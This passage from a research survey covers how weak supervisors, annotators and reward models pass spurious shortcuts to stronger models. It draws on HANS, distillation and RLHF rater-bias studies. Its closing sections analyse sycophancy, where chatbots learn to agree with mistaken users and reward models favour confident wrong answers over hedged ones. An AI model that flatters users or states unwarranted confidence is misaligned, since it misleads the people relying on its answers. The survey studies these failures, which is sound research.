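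Selection helps students of skewed supervisors because the examples the students are most confident about come almost entirely from the majority group and nearly always have correct labels. Keeping only those examples brings the pool's minority share closer to that of the supervisor's training data. The student therefore improves by discarding most of the conflict examples, along with their wrong labels.

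This works only if the student is unsure about the examples its supervisor gets wrong, and Dong and colleagues' BERT classifiers were often sure about such examples.

Two details make the gains harder to interpret. First, Liu and colleagues tried several values for q and for the share of examples to keep, and when they needed a validation set, they took a fifth of the balanced test data, which has clean labels. A developer without such labels might choose worse settings, as Zhu and colleagues found with earlier methods. Second, the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues had proposed already achieved part of the improvement. On Waterbirds with a skewed supervisor, it came within about 3.4 percentage points of the new method's 32% worst-group improvement, though it did much less for average accuracy.

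### Supervisors that label by the cue outright

In this theory, the supervisor's model has the same form as the rule that determines the label, and only its weights are imprecise. The supervisor's error is proportional to c, which shrinks as its training set grows and would be zero if its training labels had no noise. With enough data, it would label cows in deserts correctly even if they made up only 1% of its training photographs.

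In *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lei distinguishes two explanations for why students outperform their supervisors. The student may know something the supervisor doesn't, or it may use the same knowledge more efficiently. The theory of matching shares relies on the second explanation. A supervisor that labels examples by their background or a keyword lacks the target concept, so its student can do better only by using its own knowledge.

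The guarantee for matching shares of conflict examples doesn't extend to a supervisor that learned a spurious correlation. If a small model labels film reviews by the word "brilliant", and conflict examples make up 20% of both its training data and the pool, the shares match. But a student that can detect the word and trains until it fits the labels still copies the rule and gains nothing, as in the linear theory.

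Some of the practical advice may still apply, for a different reason. If the developer could remove all the conflict examples from the pool, the keyword and sentiment would fit the remaining labels equally well, and the student's choice would depend on which is more salient. That is better than training on labels that favor the keyword, but the student might still choose the keyword.

Real supervisors are probably both imprecise and reliant on a spurious cue. The ImageNet-9 supervisors trained on skewed data never saw an object on a mismatched background, so their training did little to discourage relying on the background. Their students were still more accurate than the supervisors, but that doesn't show that the students relied less on the background, since they might have just recognized the objects better. Comparing the students' background mistakes with those of a student trained on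 clean labels would help separate the two explanations.

Li and Cai use an example to show that unlabeled data isn't enough to determine how harmful a supervisor's errors are. They construct two worlds that have the same inputs, supervisors and students and differ only in the correct labels. Training on one supervisor's labels raises the average squared error by 1 in the first world and lowers it by 3 in the second.

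### Unfamiliar data and biased teachers

A change in group shares is one kind of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested larger shifts. They trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and had it label versions corrupted in 19 different ways. On 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor.

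They found a similar problem with natural shifts. On ordinary ImageNet images, a much stronger student trained on labels from an older image model, AlexNet, reached 66.8% accuracy, for a PGR of about 0.61. When AlexNet had to label images from new wildlife cameras, new hospitals or a different period of satellite photography, the average PGR was only 0.02. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ in difficulty. The shift had a much smaller effect in one language experiment, where supervisors trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness instead. The PGR was 0.22 with the shift and 0.23 without it, though the shifted case had three times as many training examples.

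Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student trains first on examples where they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, RAVEN's average PGR on the shifted image datasets was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for equal weights. The supervisors usually differed only in their random starting points, so they could easily share a bias. If they all rely on the background, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct.

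Researchers have found that bias also passes from strong teachers to weaker students in *knowledge distillation*. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) report in *Teacher's pet* that distillation can reduce accuracy on small subgroups even as it raises average accuracy, because students inherit and amplify the teacher's errors on those subgroups.

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) gives an example with two networks of the same size. A student trained to classify gender from photographs of faces was about equally accurate across seven racial groups. Its teacher, trained on a different mix of faces, was more accurate overall but relatively poor on one group. When the student learned from the teacher's outputs on the original, fairer dataset, its overall accuracy rose, but it improved less on that group, so it became less fair even though its training images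 had not changed.

Students can also learn useful properties from a teacher. In the same paper, a teacher trained to disregard changes in color gave the same answer for 92.5% of images after their colors changed. Its student did so for 82.1% of images, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher, although neither student had trained on altered colors. But resistance to spurious correlations seems harder to pass on. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) finds that distillation weakens this resistance overall, and that the effect differs considerably between types of bias.

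## Which cues do pretrained models prefer, and does size help?

When the keyword and sentiment fit every label equally well, the student's choice depends on preferences it had before training on the labels. Researchers have measured such preferences in many models, and some have asked whether larger models are more likely to prefer the intended concept.

### Predictivity, availability and pretraining

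A model's choice between two features depends on how reliably each one indicates the training labels and how easily the model can extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties *predictivity* and *availability*. A feature is more available if it takes up more of the input or takes less computation to recover.

To see how a feature's reliability and availability interact, they generated datasets with a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time. The shortcut was less reliable, but they made it more available by amplifying its signal in the input. They then compared each trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

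In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time. Given the built-in correlation between the features, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the shortcut's weight and is right 90.7% of the time, hardly better than using the core feature alone. But when the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, the networks relied on the shortcut too much, and deeper networks did so more. An image-recognition network behaved similarly when the features were the colors of a circle and a square. It relied more on the larger shape's color, even when that color was less reliable.

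Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. In the linear theory of weak-to-strong training, a feature's prominence affects how soon an unpenalized student learns it but not the student's final solution. In a nonlinear network, however, a prominent feature may keep some of its advantage to the end of training.

Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation to the correct label.

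For a pretrained model, a feature's salience means how available it is at the start of fine-tuning, which depends on pretraining. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model is predicted by how extractable the feature is after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends their work to models that learn from rewards instead of labels.

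### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules in preference to complex ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this precise by treating learning as data compression. For N labels, the cost of a rule is

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label.

The extra bits come from the rule's wrong or uncertain predictions. An ideal learner picks the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, so it prefers simple rules when data are scarce and accurate ones when data are plentiful.

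Suppose an untrained network needs 50 bits to describe the keyword rule for film reviews and 200 bits to describe sentiment. With clean labels, sentiment needs no more bits, while a keyword that is right 80% of the time needs another 0.72 bits per label. The keyword gives the shorter total description until the network has seen about 208 labels (150 / 0.72), and after that sentiment does.

Marty and colleagues use the amount of data a network needs to learn a rule to estimate the rule's description length. They tested their theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as above or below 5. The digit's color was a simple but unreliable cue. Small watermarks were more reliable, but the network had to learn many separate patterns to use them. As the training set grew, networks switched from color to the digit's shape in one version of the task, and from shape to the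 watermarks in another. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually.

The watermarks resemble a small model's idiosyncratic mistakes, which take a lot of data to learn, while the color is more like a keyword.

Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs less new information to describe a complex rule, because it has already absorbed much of what the description requires. Their networks started from random weights, so the experiments don't test this. The nature of the simplicity bias is also somewhat uncertain. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, suggests that networks may actually favor frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in most data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that the bias depends on design choices, especially the function each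 neuron applies to its input.

### Which feature wins when both fit every label?

The most direct way to measure a preference is to train on fully ambiguous data and then test on conflict examples. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this with RoBERTa in *Learning Which Features Matter*. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" somewhere before "a", while no negative sentence had either. The researchers paired four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 such tasks. They also fine-tuned each model on unambiguous versions to check that it could learn each feature on its own.

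They compared models pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words with the standard RoBERTa, which they estimate saw about 30 billion. Zhu and colleagues put that figure at about 100 billion. Most models could learn the grammatical features from unambiguous labels, even after little pretraining. But on ambiguous data, all except the standard model preferred the surface features overall, and even the standard model often did. Models therefore needed much more pretraining to prefer grammatical features than to represent them.

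The researchers measured how strong these preferences were by replacing a small part of the training data with conflict examples labeled by the grammatical rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of conflict examples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (standard RoBERTa) | Already winning in many runs at 0% |

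In one task, the standard model needed only 10 conflict examples among 10,000 to adopt the grammatical rule. Model size may explain some of the trend, since the researchers also considered smaller models for the smaller text collections.

The preference also depended on the cue. Most models favored grammar over sentence length even without conflict examples, but they strongly favored capitalization over grammar. The standard model usually ignored whether a sentence contained "the", even when that word predicted every label. This is encouraging for the film reviews, but a model is probably more likely to rely on "brilliant" than on "the" because "brilliant" expresses sentiment.

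Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, ran an experiment much closer to the film reviews. They prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labeled reviews in which sentiment and another feature both fit every label. The other feature was length, final punctuation, or whether the review contained a word such as "food", among others. On 1,200 reviews where the two features disagreed, both versions strongly preferred sentiment.

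The preference did not extend to every task. When comparing two texts, the original GPT-3 tended to prefer shallow features such as word overlap, while a version trained to follow instructions preferred the intended task. Neither model showed a clear preference when recognizing toxic comments. A model that readily uses a concept in one task may therefore rely on a surface cue instead in another.

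Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so fine-tuning may give different results. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative one does. The model learns to predict positive sentiment when a review mentions the ambiance. The cue and the model differ from those in Si and colleagues' experiment, so we can't attribute the different result to fine-tuning alone.

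When two rules fit the training data and neither is much simpler than the other, a model may not settle on one. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 200 arithmetic examples, each with two input numbers. Adding 2 to the first number and subtracting 2 from the second both always gave the correct answer. On new examples where the rules disagreed, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

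### Word overlap and the HANS test

Natural training data usually contain a few correctly labeled exceptions to a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines how models respond to these exceptions in *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. In MNLI, a common training set for this task, the first sentence usually implies the second if the second uses only words from the first. But "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".

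The HANS test is built around such cases. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, that cover general word overlap and two narrower versions of the same shortcut. A model that relies on overlap will answer "implied" every time, which is correct for half of the pairs and wrong for the other half.

BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut works, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the pairs where the shortcut fails, it scored 16% for general word overlap, and 4% and 16% for the two narrower versions. It got every example wrong when the two sentences only swapped subject and object, although other research had found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects. Crowdworkers did not show the same drop, scoring about 75% on pairs where the shortcut works and 77% on pairs where it fails.

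MNLI contains few examples that would teach a model to abandon the shortcut. Among its 392,702 training examples, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could label them correctly using another shortcut. When the researchers added 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates to the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Some of this gain may come from learning the templates, since BERT did well on some types of example that the researchers left out of training but failed completely on others.

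### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI. They compared the models' accuracy on the general word-overlap part of HANS after one and six passes through the training data.

| Model | Passes through the data | Accuracy where overlap gives the right answer | Accuracy where it gives the wrong answer |
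|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT base | 6 | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT large | 1 | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT large | 6 | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Both size and longer training helped considerably. Little of this improvement was visible in ordinary validation accuracy, where all eight results were between 83.8% and 89.3%.

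A model can rely less on a shortcut without learning the concept. Between the first pass and the sixth, the gap between BERT base's two scores shrank from 93.7 points to 18.5. But its average accuracy over the two halves rose only from about 50% to 53%, so it mostly went from making a consistent error to guessing. RoBERTa base's average accuracy rose from about 55% to 87%.

Size helped much less on another task, recognizing paraphrases. A model that relies on word overlap will treat "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as equivalent. After six passes, RoBERTa base classified 21.9% of such pairs correctly and RoBERTa large 23.9%. The best model tested, ELECTRA large, reached 42.0%.

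Bandel and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger models to pretraining. By the usual measure, the large models were only 4% to 8% better than the base models at predicting ordinary sentences, but 15% to 33% better at predicting unlikely ones. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from rare cases, including the few MNLI examples that contradict the overlap rule. The evidence is indirect, since predicting an unusual sentence is a different task from learning an exception during fine-tuning.

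### Do newer models still take shortcuts?

Models much larger than RoBERTa large can still fail HANS. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion reached about 92% and 93% on MNLI after fine-tuning. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, they scored only 39.2% and 45.1%.

These scores don't show that newer models are worse than RoBERTa large. They cover all three versions of the overlap shortcut, whereas the 92.4% above covers only the general one. The newer models were also trained on a small subset of MNLI, with only small added components updated. A tenth of MNLI would contain only about 26 of the 261 exceptions. Still, the scores show that neither size nor extensive pretraining guarantees that a model will avoid a familiar shortcut when exceptions are scarce.

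One reason may be that word overlap remains salient in newer models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shared most of its words but had a different meaning. In the internal representations of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the original was often closer to the sentence with shared words than to the paraphrase. This happened less in later layers but never disappeared. Instruction tuning mainly improved the later layers. The study measured representations, so it doesn't show which feature a fine-tuned model would use.

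In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. They varied the degree of spurious correlation between 10% and 90%. Stronger correlation often, but not always, hurt performance, and no method was best in every case.

*Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about videos. On one benchmark, a fine-tuned model was no more accurate than the original, but its accuracy without the video rose by 17.0 points. It apparently relied less on the video and more on patterns in the questions and answers. On another benchmark, fine-tuning taught the model the shortcut but also made it better at using the video.

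Shortcut use may also depend on how much of the model a developer updates. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which simulates how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation, measured how often predictions changed after a shortcut feature was removed. On one dataset, Qwen changed its answer in 11% of cases after full fine-tuning, but never when only its final layer had been updated. Shortcut use was low overall. However, Burns and colleagues' students gained considerably more from full fine-tuning, so updating less of the model to avoid a shortcut could also reduce the improvement over the supervisor.

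The clearest recent comparisons of size use prompting instead of fine-tuning. *FLUKE* (2025) altered math word problems and gave them to Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Sensitivity to spelling changes was 10% for the smallest model and 2% for the other two. Sensitivity to negation was 22%, 17% and 18%, from the smallest model to the largest. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on answering questions from supplied documents. Larger models were generally less sensitive to irrelevant features of the documents, but the sensitivity never disappeared.

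Models that reason before answering might do better, but the evidence conflicts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from inference examples or shuffled their words. Both fine-tuned models and large language models kept much of their accuracy, which suggests that the remaining text contains cues to the answer. The results were similar on 368 new examples that no model could have memorized. The only exception was a reasoning model. But in the study of supplied documents, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less robust than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from.

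### When the cue labels the conflict examples

All these fine-tuning experiments used correct or ambiguous labels, whereas a heuristic labeler gives conflict examples the wrong label. Marty and colleagues' formula shows how much the wrong labels matter. Suppose the student initially prefers one rule by 20 bits, roughly the million-to-one odds in the earlier Bayesian example, and the keyword and sentiment again disagree on a fifth of the reviews.

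| Labels on conflict examples | Student initially prefers sentiment | Student initially prefers the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sentiment throughout | Keyword for about 28 labels, then sentiment |
| No conflict examples | Sentiment throughout | Keyword throughout |
| From the keyword rule | Sentiment for about 28 labels, then keyword | Keyword throughout |

Longer training can therefore have opposite effects. It gave models more time to learn from correctly labeled exceptions in Bandel and colleagues' experiments, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with rule-based labels, it shifted RoBERTa's predictions away from the clean labels and toward the rules.

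Si and colleagues offer some evidence that an initial preference for the concept can persist despite at least a few wrongly labeled examples. When the prompt included conflict examples labeled by the surface feature, the instruction-trained GPT-3 followed that feature on 51.6% of test examples, averaged over all tasks, up from 30.5% with ambiguous prompts. For sentiment, it continued to prefer the concept even when the labels clearly followed punctuation. But a prompt of 16 examples gives the model far less evidence than fine-tuning on thousands, and doesn't change its weights.

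Whether size helps with a heuristic labeler depends on why larger models do better on HANS. If pretraining gives them a stronger initial preference for the concept, they should take longer to adopt the labeler's shortcut. If they just learn faster from rare examples, as Bandel and colleagues suggest, they may also learn faster from conflict examples with the wrong labels. HANS results can't distinguish these explanations, because the exceptions in MNLI are labeled correctly, so both predict the same improvement. Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copy fewer of a small model's mistakes can't distinguish them either, because those mistakes, unlike a keyword shortcut, may be hard to learn at any size.

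## Do human and AI raters pass on their shortcuts?

Researchers know the rule behind a labeler they build, but they have to infer human annotators' shortcuts from how people work. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022) tried this with 73 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote a difficult multiple-choice question about each, marking one of four options as correct.

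The researchers logged the time and keystrokes that went into the 1,225 questions and looked for six habits that suggest mental shortcuts. Working fast and writing little suggest *satisficing*, or settling for something good enough. Listing the correct option first, or taking it from the passage's first or last sentence, suggests that the annotator used whatever came to mind most easily. Repeating one's own phrasing or copying the passage's suggests that the annotator relied on familiar patterns. The habits generally showed a moderate correlation with annotators' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers.

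For each habit, they trained a question-answering model on questions from the third of annotators who showed the habit most. They compared this model with others trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen annotators.

| Habit | Accuracy after training on annotators with the habit | Accuracy after training on random annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Working fast | 84.27% | 87.42% |
| Writing little | 85.06% | 88.56% |
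| Listing the correct option first | 87.33% | 87.92% |
| Using the first or last sentence | 84.78% | 88.07% |
| Repeating one's own phrasing | 86.86% | 86.64% |
| Copying the passage | 83.75% | 86.94% |
| All habits combined | 83.40% | 86.94% |

Part of the gap may come from the tests, because each model answered questions from the annotators it had not trained on. The model trained on fast workers therefore answered only slower workers' questions, while the models trained on random annotators also answered some from fast workers. Malaviya and colleagues found that annotators with these habits tended to write questions that models could answer from only part of the input, so the model trained on fast workers probably had the harder test.

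The annotators also wrote the questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of easy questions. The researchers excluded invalid questions, which should have left mostly correct answers. The hurried annotators' data is therefore more like MNLI, which contains few exceptions to its shortcut, than like the keyword rule's labels, which are wrong on every exception. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would need to have hurried and careful annotators label the same questions, then use the same test to compare models trained on each set of labels.

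### How a rater's preference becomes a reward

People who rate chatbot responses usually judge text they did not write, which removes part of this problem. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. A *reward model*, usually a fine-tuned language model, then learns to give each response a score r that predicts these choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

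This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains a chatbot to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The rater is the weak supervisor, the reward model is the student, and the target concept is which response is better. Developers can also replace the rater with an *AI judge*, a language model prompted to compare responses.

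If raters favor a cue, the reward model learns to reward it. Suppose that when two responses are equally good, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer response ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. When the shorter response is better but its content raises its score by less than 0.41, the reward model ranks the worse response first. Such pairs are the preference-data equivalent of conflict examples.

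### How well cues predict raters' choices

Length is the most studied cue. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) wrote a labeling function that chooses the longer response and checked it against four sets of preference labels.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | How often the longer response won |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 69.97% |
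| UltraFeedback, average of several ratings | GPT-4 | 67.43% |
| UltraFeedback, single overall score | GPT-4 | 56.99% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 52.36% |

A reward model whose only input was which response is longer would give the longer one a bonus of about 0.85 on MT-Bench but only 0.09 on HH-RLHF. The two versions of UltraFeedback use the same GPT-4 ratings, so how a developer turns judgments into labels can also change how well a cue predicts those labels.

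These figures don't isolate raters' preference for length, because the MT-Bench responses came from six models of different ability, and the better models may have written more. On HH-RLHF, length barely predicted the labels, though raters there may have relied on other cues.

Hauptvogel and colleagues also trained reward models on labels from simple rules based on features such as length, reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary. On MT-Bench, a reward model trained on 989 human-labeled comparisons reached an F1 score of 71.2%. Adding 16,522 comparisons labeled by the rules raised this to 78.2%, although the rules together matched only about 68% of the human choices. The student therefore seems to have learned more than the rules, but it also had human labels, and the test set had only 386 comparisons. Results for comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response would show whether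 the student also came to rely more on length. On HH-RLHF, adding the rules' labels to 7,236 human-labeled comparisons gave no improvement.

Cues other than length also affect raters' choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find recurring differences between responses, then estimated how much each one affected the rater's choice with length held constant. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of chatbot responses, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In the HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. Among Reddit users, a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points.

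These are correlations, so the formatted responses may have been better in other ways. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature from its correlation with the labels whether or not the feature influenced the raters.

### Changing the cue and keeping the content

Researchers can test whether a judge relies on a cue by changing only that cue in a response. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a particular kind of formatting from responses and asked AI judges and reward models to compare the versions with and without it. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the formatted version in 89.5% of pairs for bold text, 87.3% for links, 86.8% for emojis, and 75.8% for lists.

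Reward models varied much more. One preferred the version with emojis in only 15% of pairs, while a related type of model that writes critiques preferred it in 97%. A reward model preferred lists in 68.5% of pairs, and in 84% after its developers retrained it to remove other biases.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent, while holding the correctness of the answers fixed. To test for length bias, they made correct answers to math problems wordier, increasing the average from 171 words to 477, and compared both versions with the same wrong answer. The older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones chose it less often, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and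 seem to have overcorrected.

All five reward models penalized expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when Fein and colleagues began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The models also scored a confident wrong answer higher than the same wrong answer with a hedge, though a person who wants honest answers would prefer the hedged one.

### Does the reward model amplify the rater's bias?

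A reward model can be biased without having amplified its raters' bias, since the raters may have been equally biased. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore collected human and model judgments of the same pairs of responses. They used GPT-4o to make responses longer, more structured, more technical, more agreeable or vaguer, and then to rewrite the results without the added feature, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

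Raters preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while four reward models preferred it in an average of 60.1%. For technical jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for the raters and +0.36 for the reward models. The signs differ, so the reward models were not simply amplifying these raters' preferences. But the reward models favored lists about as much as the raters did, choosing the structured version in 89.5% of pairs.

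The raters in this experiment were not the people whose choices had trained the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, those people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response contained it, so the reward models may have learned their tolerance for jargon from the training labels. This explanation works less well for length and vagueness, because the reward models favored both features even though their correlations with the training labels were about the same as with the new raters' choices. The models seem to favor length and vagueness more than the people who labeled the training data did, although 100 pairs per feature is a small sample.

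Comparing preference rates can also make amplification look greater than it is. A reward model that correctly predicts a 60% preference for length will score the longer of two otherwise equal responses higher every time, giving it a preference rate of 100%, while a majority of three raters would choose the longer response in only 65% of pairs. This effect pushes rates away from 50%, so it can't explain the results on length and jargon. The reward models' rate for length was on the opposite side of 50% from the raters' rate, and their rate for jargon was much closer to 50% than the raters' was.

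Another experiment seems to show extreme amplification. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing a list from a training set, and the resulting reward model scored the response with a list higher in 51% of controlled pairs. They then added comparisons in which a response with a list beat the same response without one. The 51% rose to 71.5% when these comparisons made up only 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%.

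But the added comparisons were the only ones that involved lists, and the list won every time. A reward model that fully reproduced this pattern would always choose the list, so 77.5% shows only partial reproduction. The small share of biased data is misleading because the reward model learns about a cue mainly from comparisons in which the responses differ on it, and all of those were biased.

### What optimization adds

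The amplification is clearer once a developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the standard objective, which maximizes reward while limiting how far the chatbot moves from its original behavior. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favors it, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

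Suppose a chatbot writes long and short responses equally often and equally well. If the reward model has learned the 60% preference for length exactly, it gives long responses a bonus of ln 1.5, and the odds of a long response become 1.5^β.

| Strength of optimization (β) | Share of long responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

The reward model has only reproduced the raters' slight preference for long responses, but strong optimization makes the chatbot write long responses almost every time. Generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward has the same effect. If the chatbot writes four, each with a 50% chance of being long, the one kept will be long 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

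Shapira and colleagues prove that the same reasoning applies to any behavior. Optimization makes a behavior more common if responses that show it tend to have a larger e^(βr). The change also depends on how often the original chatbot shows the behavior. If it almost never does, optimization has little to amplify.

Zhang and colleagues observed the effect when training a chatbot. They had it write several responses to each prompt, ranked the responses with a reward model, and trained the chatbot to prefer the best to the worst. The chatbot came to use more bold text and lists with all four reward models they tried, including the one trained without examples of either.

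### Agreeing with a mistaken user

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with users when the facts or good judgment call for disagreement. It can arise as a shortcut because agreeing with users is correct whenever they are right. The conflict examples are prompts from mistaken users.

An early analysis, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), used features of the responses to predict which ones raters chose in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favored responses that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favored truthful ones.

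Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these two preferences by whether the user's claim was valid. They used an AI grader to score how agreeable each response was, then calculated how often the winning response was more agreeable than the loser, minus how often it was less agreeable. They studied HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

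| The user's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found little support in the data for the idea that raters broadly reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena's users strongly favored agreement even with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a dataset full of valid claims can teach a reward model that agreement is good in general, even if the raters had good reasons for every choice.

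Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models apply such a rule to false claims. They used only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing, which rules out ignorance as the cause of any failures. When the user made a wrong suggestion, the five models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, with the older model doing worst.

Shapira and colleagues compared the average reward scores of 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they selected the highest-scoring of several responses, drawing more candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimization can therefore strengthen either agreement or correction, depending on which scores higher.

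Agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where agreement would be dangerous. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the reward model learns log-odds, and their average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09, because raters reject agreement so consistently in the dangerous cases.

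Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share any mistaken belief in the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, human raters and reward models both chose the more agreeable response about half the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as judges, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

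The instructions a developer gives the judge also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote scoring guides that either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony, then used the judges' scores to train a small Llama model. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the guides that emphasized these values. However, the researchers had searched for values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

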